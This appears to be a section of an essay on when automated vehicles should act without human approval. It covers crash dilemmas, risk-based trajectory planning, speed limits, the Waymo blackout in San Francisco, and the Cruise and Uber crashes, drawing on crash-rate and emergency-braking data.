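In the first version, every rule except the coin toss lets the car stay in its lane. The third version is the familiar dilemma, in which the ban on offsetting leads to the loss of a life. The Road Traffic Act doesn't clearly settle it. The duty to reduce damage might favour the swerve, but the Act contains no rule about the number of people at risk. In all three versions, the Act forbids changing the answer because the person ahead is a child and the others are old.

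The uncertain version is the most realistic, and it poses a problem for both sides. A car that minimises expected deaths steers towards two people who were safe, because each of them will probably escape. The expected number of deaths from swerving equals the chance that each of the two is hit, so swerving is better only if that chance is below 30%. A car that estimates the chance at 25% when it is really 35% will swerve and make things worse. Hölzer's doubts about prediction therefore matter most when the expected deaths from the two options are close. But if the chance were really 2%, not swerving would leave one person facing a 30% risk to spare two others a risk of 1% each, and it is hard to see how this respects anybody's dignity.

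### Risk on ordinary roads

True dilemmas are probably very rare. For one to arise, the car must be unable to stop but still able to steer, every path must lead to serious harm, and the car must detect all this within about a second. Kirchmair accepts that cars won't constantly face such cases, but points out that even extraordinary ones will occur given enough cars and miles. If a dilemma arose once in a billion miles, the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year would produce about 3,000 cases. If each killed one person, they would still account for a small share of US road deaths, which numbered about 43,000 in 2021.

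Cars distribute risk mostly in ordinary driving. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a two-way road. If it passes close, the cyclist's chance of serious injury is 10 in a hundred million, and the chances for the car's passenger and an oncoming driver are 1 in a hundred million each. If it moves further out, the cyclist's chance falls to 5, but the other two rise to 4 each. Passing close has the lower total risk, 12 against 13, while moving out is better for the person most at risk and spreads the risk more evenly. Any position on the road favours somebody, and over millions of journeys some people will be hurt who would have been safe under a different setting.

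Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues built this kind of comparison into trajectory planning, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. Their 2023 planning algorithm scores each possible path by the total risk, the risk to the person worst off and how equally the path treats people. It also considers who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. For the cyclist, total risk favours the close pass, while the risk to the person worst off and equal treatment favour moving out, so the choice depends on how the algorithm weights them. If neither path is below the maximum risk, the car has to wait behind the cyclist.

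People who want to keep the choice of victims closed to machines can't ban every choice that distributes risk, because a car makes one whenever it chooses its position on the road. They need a line between ordinary risk and sacrifice. An expert group appointed by the European Commission acknowledged in 2020 that switching from generally minimising risk to handling a dilemma might be difficult for a car, and offered no complete solution. One way to draw the line is to set a maximum acceptable risk. Engineers could let the car trade small risks freely, but forbid it to steer towards anyone whose chance of death would then exceed, say, 1%. In the uncertain version of the crash, this limit would rule out the swerve if the chance of a hit were 25%, and just permit it if the chance were 2%.

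Kirchmair and Paulo argued in 2023 that trajectory planning needs precise legal rules, not just ethical guidelines. Kirchmair also criticizes the German Act, partly because its duty to "reduce harm" leaves carmakers too much freedom. A public limit on the risk a car may impose would restrict that freedom better than a general ban on offsetting, because engineers can't translate such a ban into code without deciding what probability counts as a sacrifice.

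The ban on personal characteristics is easier to write, but cars can treat people unequally without weighing anyone's worth. Hölzer notes that sensors have more trouble detecting children because they are small, and that training data may contain too few people from some groups. To correct this, engineers have to label people by the categories the car may not use to rank them, and measure its performance separately by size or skin tone. A carmaker that ignored these categories would comply with the wording of the ban but might still sell a car that hits more children.

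## The case for preventing the emergency or stopping safely

A car that can always stop in time never has to choose whom to hit, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine applies the brakes. Some people therefore think that a debate about emergency exceptions should start with the earlier choices that usually cause the shortage of time: how fast a machine travels, where it operates and how early it warns people. Whoever made those choices had months to think. If the choices leave no time for a human decision, people who hold this view would change them and keep the rule.

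### Time lost through earlier choices

In rule 5 of its report, the German Ethics Commission says designers must build automated vehicles so that critical situations, including dilemmas, don't arise. It wants designers to use every available technical means, such as limiting the vehicles to traffic they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, signaling to people at risk, and relying on roads equipped to prevent hazards. The vehicles should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

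Rule 17 applies the same idea inside the car, where abrupt handovers to the driver should be virtually unnecessary. The Commission adds that systems must adapt to how people communicate, instead of requiring people to improve their abilities. If drivers need 7 seconds to understand a scene, the carmaker can't demand that they learn to do it in 2. It has to make the car detect roadworks earlier or slow down.

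If the law let a machine act alone whenever no human could have decided in time, companies would also have less reason to leave time for a human decision. A company that ran its taxis past parked cars at 50 km/h would meet more of these cases than one that ran them at 30 km/h, so its taxis could act alone more often. Criminal law addresses this problem by limiting the necessity defense. In California, for example, defendants can't use it if they substantially contributed to the emergency.

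These arguments don't settle what the car should do once the child is in front of it. Most people who want to prevent emergencies still want the car to brake in the ones that remain. They would add a requirement that a company relying on the exception first explain why there was no time for a human to decide.

### Speeds that a human could supervise

Liu and Xu consider going further. They suggest that it may be necessary to slow the machine's decisions or narrow their scope until human supervisors can keep up, though they concede that this would take away some of the technology's value.

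The child who steps out 25 metres ahead shows how much. With the same braking as before, a car travelling at v metres per second stops in time after a delay of t seconds if v × t + v² / 14 is no more than 25 metres. That gives these maximum speeds:

| Who has to respond | Delay | Highest speed at which the car stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine (assumed delay) | 0.3 s | 60 km/h |
| Surprised driver | 1.5 s | 39 km/h |
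| Driver called back from automation | 2.25 s | 31 km/h |
| Remote operator (assumed delay) | 3 s | 26 km/h |
| Person who thinks for 10 seconds | 10 s | 9 km/h |

Many cities already accept speeds close to those in the middle of the table. But 9 km/h is a jogging pace, and hardly anyone would use a car that slow. Lower speeds can give people time to react, but realistically not enough time to make a deliberate decision. When prevention works, it is mostly because the car stops and no decision is needed.

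Regulators can also restrict where a machine operates. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one of the company's cars had failed to recognise a Highway Patrol blockade. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo itself pointed to recent encounters with construction zones on another freeway. The company then stopped freeway driving across the United States. It had offered this in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The DMV's order is an example of the first of the Commission's means, although the regulator used it only after the cars had run into trouble.

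### Casualties after lower speed limits

Helsinki went a full year without a traffic death, from July 2024 to July 2025. In some years of the 1980s, around 30 people died. More than half of the city's streets now have a 30 km/h limit. City officials partly credited the lower limits, along with redesigned streets, speed cameras and good public transport, but nobody can separate these effects in a single city. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. A city that averaged three deaths a year would have none in about one year in twenty.

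A larger test began in September 2023, when Wales lowered the default limit on most built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph (32 km/h). Over roughly the next year, police recorded about a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads combined. The two have to be counted together because most of the roads moved from one group to the other. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group within Wales, because the whole country changed on the same day. The pandemic had also distorted the figures for some of the earlier years. The drop is large for a general trend to explain, but a trend may account for some of it.

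Two studies with better controls disagree. In 2009 Chris Grundy and colleagues reported that, over 20 years in London, 20 mph zones reduced casualties by about 42% after allowing for the general decline. Most of those zones had speed humps or other physical measures. In 2022 Ruth Hunter and colleagues reported on central Belfast, where the city had put up 20 mph signs and little else. Average speeds fell by less than 1 mph over three years, and the drop in casualties wasn't statistically significant. Apparently a lower limit helps if drivers slow down. It should therefore be more effective for automated cars, whose makers can program them to obey it.

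These figures are better evidence for lower speeds than for a theory about decision time. A car at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, so a pedestrian may survive even if the driver never reacts. Casualty counts don't separate people the driver had time to avoid from people the car hit less hard.

### What prevention can't do

Other people create many emergencies. The Ethics Commission concedes in its introduction that current technology cannot prevent every accident in mixed traffic, so programmers have to make decisions about the rest. A car could in principle allow for a hidden child behind every parked van, but only by driving slowly. If the child might step out 5 metres ahead, a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds has to stay below about 23 km/h to stop in time, and a surprised human driver below about 11 km/h. Waymo's taxi in Santa Monica was travelling at 27 km/h,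 which is faster than either limit.

Driving more slowly also has drawbacks. The Welsh government estimated the cost of longer journeys at about £4.5 billion over 30 years. Nearly half a million people signed a petition against the 20 mph limit, and councils have since begun returning some roads to 30 mph. If automated taxis were much slower than other traffic, passengers might go back to human drivers, which would reduce safety if the taxis drove more safely.

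The third difficulty is that stopping isn't always possible or safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all, and a stopped car is still an obstacle. Hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, much as a human driver should, but sometimes a taxi first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker doesn't drive the car, but the car waits for the reply.

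Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. It had detected dark signals from about noon, and for the first few hours its cars had little trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

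Most of the crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. One taxi could stop several times, so several accounts of the blackout were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled taxis. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Traffic was bad everywhere, so some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals.

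The remaining cases still caused serious trouble. At a public hearing in March 2026, summarised by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), officials described at least three taxis that had directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

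Waymo's remote workers fell behind that evening because too many requests arrived. No collision was imminent, and a person could probably have answered any one of the requests in seconds. But Waymo had about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose a worker can answer two requests a minute and three arrive. The queue grows by one every minute, so after 20 minutes a new request waits 10 minutes for a reply, even though the worker hasn't slowed down.

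Liu and Xu cite a rate of 0.3 requests per thousand miles in 2023 as a sign of how well Waymo's system worked. That average is a poor guide to what happens in a power cut, which makes hundreds of cars send the same request in the same hour. Liu and Xu also describe Waymo's cars as parking in a safe area when remote help doesn't come in time, but on 20 December some of them waited in the junction.

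The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thinks that this kind of stop shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition, and had urged SAE for four years to set a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith says, it arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. Smith also noticed that some taxis were blocking each other, so somebody had to free them in the right order. That is hard if the company's systems treat each car separately.

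### More staff or fewer requests

Waymo has since set up a system that alerts its staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars that receive this information no longer have to contact remote workers at dark signals.

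Waymo dealt with the shortage of human time mainly by reducing the need for it, replacing thousands of separate confirmations with one advance decision about blackouts. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who had called the hearing, said instead that Waymo had to be able to draw on a much larger workforce in an emergency.

Extra staff would have little to do on most days, and they couldn't help at all if the mobile network failed. Several experts suspected a network failure on 20 December before Waymo blamed the backlog. Reducing the number of requests could be unsafe, because Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution. If the cars misjudge dark junctions without them, they will all do so on the same evening. The 7,000 successful crossings are only partly reassuring, because the count doesn't separate the cars that had human confirmation from those that didn't.

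Both remedies overlook the decisions made earlier that afternoon. The cars ran short of human time at 5 pm, but Waymo had known about dark traffic signals since noon and had begun calling some cars back at about 3 pm, when its own buildings lost power. A manager told the hearing that Waymo hadn't paused the service sooner because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The utility's forecasts of when power would return had also been too optimistic. People made these decisions deliberately and had hours to make them. Those who want to prevent emergencies say such decisions usually cause the shortage of time.

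The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, said regulators should now require evidence that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both wanted to require further permits for companies whose fleets passed a certain size. The city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices into its software, but Waymo's representatives wouldn't commit to doing so at the hearing.

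At a conference with the state regulator in January, Waymo's representative refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed both three weeks later. Without figures like these, nobody outside a company can judge whether its cars' default is a good one.

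### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

The problem also arose outside blackouts. On 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A California law passed in 2024 required robotaxi companies to have a human answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds by 1 July 2026. Three days after that deadline, as crowds gathered in San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled and helped bring traffic to a standstill. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with major events before deploying them.

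On 8 July the US road safety agency wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles to complain of "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system isn't good enough for its job. It summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

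The letter names no company and sets no technical requirement. NHTSA added in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. City transport officials want the standards and guidance to cover streets as well as cars. In September, they called for federal rules that meet the needs of cities and first responders in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

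A robotaxi that stops can keep its passengers safe and still endanger someone else. If it blocks an ambulance, its sensors detect nothing wrong, because the person at risk is a patient several streets away.

### The Cruise crash

In another San Francisco accident, a car got out of the road quickly, as the blackout alone would suggest it should.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Up to then it had done roughly what people expect of an emergency brake, though too late to avoid her.

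But the software misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, and it was programmed to respond by leaving the traffic lane and pulling over. The taxi moved forward again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California's DMV put its speed at up to 7 mph, while Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, measured a peak of 7.7 mph. The woman survived with serious injuries.

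The taxi could have gone much further, because Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to cover up to 100 feet. It stopped early because the software registered one wheel turning at a different speed from the others and treated this as a mechanical fault. It hadn't detected that someone was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

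Before the impact, nobody could have approved anything in time. Afterwards the car was standing still, and a remote worker could have looked through its cameras before it moved again. The lack of time had justified braking without approval, but the car kept acting alone once there was time to ask. An emergency exception therefore needs a defined end, and a good one for a car is when it has hit something and come to rest.

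California suspended Cruise's permits later that month. In November the company recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay in place after a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for any single car, but a large fleet can drive 10 million miles in weeks.

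### Choosing a default for each setting

Cruise's cars moved by default and Waymo's waited. Each default made sense for the cases its designers had in mind. A car with a flat tyre should leave the lane, and a single car that is unsure about a dark junction can reasonably wait a few seconds for help. The defaults caused harm when the cars applied them in different situations. A strict ban on stopping in live lanes would have required the Cruise taxi to pull over with a woman underneath it, though such a ban might seem the natural lesson of the blackout.

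The default therefore needs its own justification in each setting. Suppose dragging someone after a collision is a hundred times worse than blocking the lane until a person has checked. The car should stay put unless the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1%. The chance is well above that if the car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer detect her. But if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, staying put could kill its passengers, so moving may be better.

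At a dark junction, by contrast, the harm from waiting depends on how many other cars are waiting too. One stationary taxi is a nuisance for two minutes, but fifty in the same district can cut off a fire station. The company can monitor this across the fleet in a way no single car can, so it could let a car wait 30 seconds for a reply while requests are few. Once the queue of requests starts to grow, it could tell the whole fleet to treat dark signals as four-way stops, or to pull over out of the traffic.

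Designers can work out most of this in advance, and regulators could ask to see it. For each situation where a car stops or waits, the company would explain what the car does if no human replies, what happens if every car in the district does it at once, and what happens if the network is down. Waymo could have answered the second question, about every car doing it at once, before December 2025, since it knew how many cars and remote workers it had.

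## Whether machines do better in the last seconds

Careful design prevents many emergencies but not all. In the rest, letting the machine act makes sense only if it does less harm than the alternative. That alternative is the default in an empty taxi and the driver's reflex in a car with a driver, so an exception for the same brake can be justified in one car and not in another.

Crash rates alone don't show whether machines do better in the last seconds. Crashes per mile equal emergencies per mile multiplied by the share of emergencies that end in a crash, and only that share concerns the last seconds. A driverless taxi that keeps to the speed limit and leaves long gaps could have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers even if it handled each emergency no better. The best data on that share come from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, because a human does the driving whether or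 not the car has the system.

### Braking for the vehicle ahead

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is a study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government whose data is analysed by the non-profit MITRE. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash the study covered.

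The researchers didn't know how far each vehicle had driven, so they used crashes in which it was hit from behind as a rough measure of time on the road. For example, if vehicles without the brake hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, and vehicles with the brake did so 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction is 49%. The analysis also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

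| Crash | Reduction | 95% interval | Crashes with / without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% | 115,223 / 467,498 |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% | 1,064 / 4,680 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% | 4,173 / 13,047 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% | 1,268 / 4,223 |

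The reduction in rear-end crashes grew from 45.5% in the oldest models to 51.6% in the newest. It was smaller in the dark and in bad weather.

Human drivers deserve some of the credit. Every vehicle with automatic braking also had a forward collision warning, so some drivers must have braked because of the warning. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, measured the two setups separately in a 2017 study of crashes in 22 states. Vehicles with warnings alone had 27% fewer rear-end crashes, and those with warnings plus automatic braking had 50% fewer. On the other hand, PARTS had data only on whether a vehicle left the factory with the system, so its figures include drivers who had switched automatic braking off.

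The choice of comparison crash could also hide crashes caused by needless braking. If such braking made equipped vehicles 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 47%. An IIHS study of pickup trucks avoided this problem by counting crashes per registered vehicle. According to F&I and Showroom, the study found 43% fewer rear-end crashes with automatic braking in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore produced similar estimates.

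All these studies compare drivers who have automatic braking with drivers who don't. They are strong evidence for letting a machine brake when the driver hasn't, which is the comparison the argument from the default depends on. They can't show that a machine working alone would do better than a driver.

### Braking for pedestrians, especially at night

The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller in the PARTS data, and the interval is wide enough that the true figure could be under 4%. The vehicle ahead is large, has lights and usually moves the same way as the car, whereas a pedestrian is small, may be half hidden and can step out less than two seconds before a collision.

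Cicchino found a larger effect in a 2022 study of about 1,500 pedestrian crashes, in which vehicles with pedestrian braking had a 27% lower risk of such a crash. But she found no benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning. PARTS found no significant difference between day and night for pedestrian crashes, though it may have had too few cases to detect one. About three in four US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, where the evidence of a benefit is weakest.

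Machines also fail in ways that people wouldn't expect. In night-time tests that IIHS published in 2025, two of three cars often failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips like a roadworker's. Such strips help drivers see a person, but they apparently made it harder for the systems in those two cars to recognise one.

In May 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for other vehicles and pedestrians. The new vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked for the night-time requirement because existing systems performed poorly in the dark.

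The standard's future is uncertain. NHTSA amended it in November 2024, then delayed the amendments' effective date in January 2025 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025). Carmakers originally had until 1 September 2029 to comply. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect. Most new cars in the United States have automatic braking anyway, because carmakers agreed in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, but that agreement didn't cover braking for pedestrians at night.

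### Robotaxi crash rates

A robotaxi has to do all the driving, so its crash record reflects its ordinary caution as well as its reactions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The safety page of Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance:

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) |
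|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 180 | about 1,020 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 88 | 169 |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

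*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes to the government, while human drivers often reported nothing. So the researchers read 977 reports on highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only crashes that met this test, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often.

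The two sources differ most over San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, whereas IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* finds only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. Injury crashes may have fallen more than minor ones. The human benchmarks also differ, because Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo's cars drive. IIHS also had only about 50 million Waymo miles across all cities, with 64 driverless crashes.

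Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no one inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in the crashes studied had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving a human driver. When Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This problem largely doesn't affect the pedestrian figures, because a pedestrian can be hurt whether or not anyone is in the car.

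*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars with driver assistance. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage, although critics object that robotaxis may look good merely because human averages include old cars.

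The evidence has other limits. IIHS left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped. Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in the distance that Waymo has covered. These results don't automatically apply to other companies, which publish little or no mileage.

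The figures are convincing evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the same streets, but they don't measure how much of the difference arises in the last two seconds. Pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93% with Waymo's cars, compared with 8.5% with pedestrian braking in ordinary cars, but Waymo's cars have different sensors and approach crossings differently. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by braking sooner or by keeping a longer gap.

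### A model of an attentive human driver

To compare humans and machines in the last seconds alone, researchers have to put both in the same emergency. Waymo does this in simulation with a model of a human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which Waymo (2022) introduced with a companion paper on response times. The modeled driver is always sober and looking at the danger, and it responds once the situation becomes surprising enough, so its reaction time depends on how suddenly the danger develops.

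Waymo tested the model driver on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, the model driver avoided 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's system avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. This comparison is more direct evidence of a machine advantage than any crash rate, but it comes from the company's own simulations of crashes in one suburb.

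The comparison is demanding because the simulated human is always attentive, which no real driver is. But the simulated human also starts at the car's own speed and position, which makes the test more lenient. The test can therefore show that the car reacted sooner than a person would have, but not that it approached as carefully.

A newer model could remove this limitation. Waymo (2026) describes Reference Driver, or ReD, which the company developed with Delft University of Technology. It can brake, swerve or do both, and it can anticipate a risk and slow down before an emergency begins. If researchers let it choose its own speed on the approach, they could compare the robotaxi's whole drive with a careful one. Waymo has released the code for research, so outsiders could make the same comparison if they had the data from a crash.

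### The speed before the Santa Monica crash

The crash in Santa Monica shows why the starting speed matters. The NTSB confirms that the car approached at 17 mph and braked, but the impact speeds of under 6 mph for the car and about 14 mph for the model driver come only from Waymo.

Those speeds imply a small difference in reaction time. At a constant deceleration of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The car must therefore have started braking about 2.3 metres, or 0.3 seconds, before the model driver would have.

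If the car took 0.3 seconds to respond and the human 0.6 seconds, the girl would have come into view about 5.9 metres ahead. From 13 mph, the human would have stopped just in time, and the machine with 1.7 metres to spare. On these assumptions, approaching 4 mph more slowly would have helped the girl more than the machine's faster reaction did.

A careful person might well have driven at 13 mph there. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB, which reviewed video, later described the vehicles beside the girl as a queue at a stop sign. Either way, there was plenty of reason to expect that a child might cross. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, and its document gives no speeds.

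It is unclear whether the car had been speeding just before the crash. The car hit the girl in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concludes that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. A car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, so this is plausible. But the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and the NTSB hasn't published its speed inside the slower zone.

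Waymo's comparison supports letting the car brake without asking anyone, but it doesn't address the objection that the car should have been driving more slowly. That concern extends beyond one street. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 over school-bus safety violations. Passing a stopped school bus is a failure of ordinary caution that fast braking only partly offsets.

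### Braking for nothing

A machine can also create an emergency by braking when the road is clear. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of sudden braking in nine months. By May it had received 758 complaints. The agency also began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas in February 2022, after 278 complaints, and widened that inquiry to about 3 million in 2024.

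Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars in 2019 because their automatic brakes could respond to objects that weren't there. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla had to correct the update within days of releasing it, which shows how quickly one mistake can reach a whole fleet.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often false stops happen. Most drivers who experience a brief one never write to the government, while a news story can prompt hundreds to do so at once. Complaint figures also leave out the crashes that the same system prevented. Regulators would need to know the rates of false stops and prevented crashes per million miles to decide whether a system brakes too readily. Standard 127 takes a first step by testing whether a car brakes needlessly when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked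 cars.

Waymo's cars don't seem to cause many crashes by braking needlessly. Frequent needless braking should lead other drivers to run into them more often than into human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into them 40% less often. The finding doesn't rule out needless braking that ends without a crash.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brake and limited its own system's braking to prevent erratic stops. The company relied on the operator to act in an emergency.

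The NTSB's investigation found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier path each time the classification changed. It didn't recognise a probable collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then suppressed hard braking for one second, to give the operator time to take over and to avoid braking for a false alarm. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

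The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, had been looking down and began to brake only after the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so in this emergency a good human driver would probably have done better than the machine.

The suppression was still a bad choice. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at about 43 mph and was roughly 23 metres from Herzberg. Full braking at 7 m/s² from then on would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph, or to about 25 mph if the brakes took 0.6 seconds to build up. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system, which had been disabled in the car, turned on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

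Uber had reserved the emergency decision for a human operator. The operator could hardly make it, because they had about a second to notice, understand and act, and received no alert. This is the strongest real example of the harm that requiring a human decision can do in the last seconds, although Uber adopted the requirement to avoid false alarms, not out of respect for human judgement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

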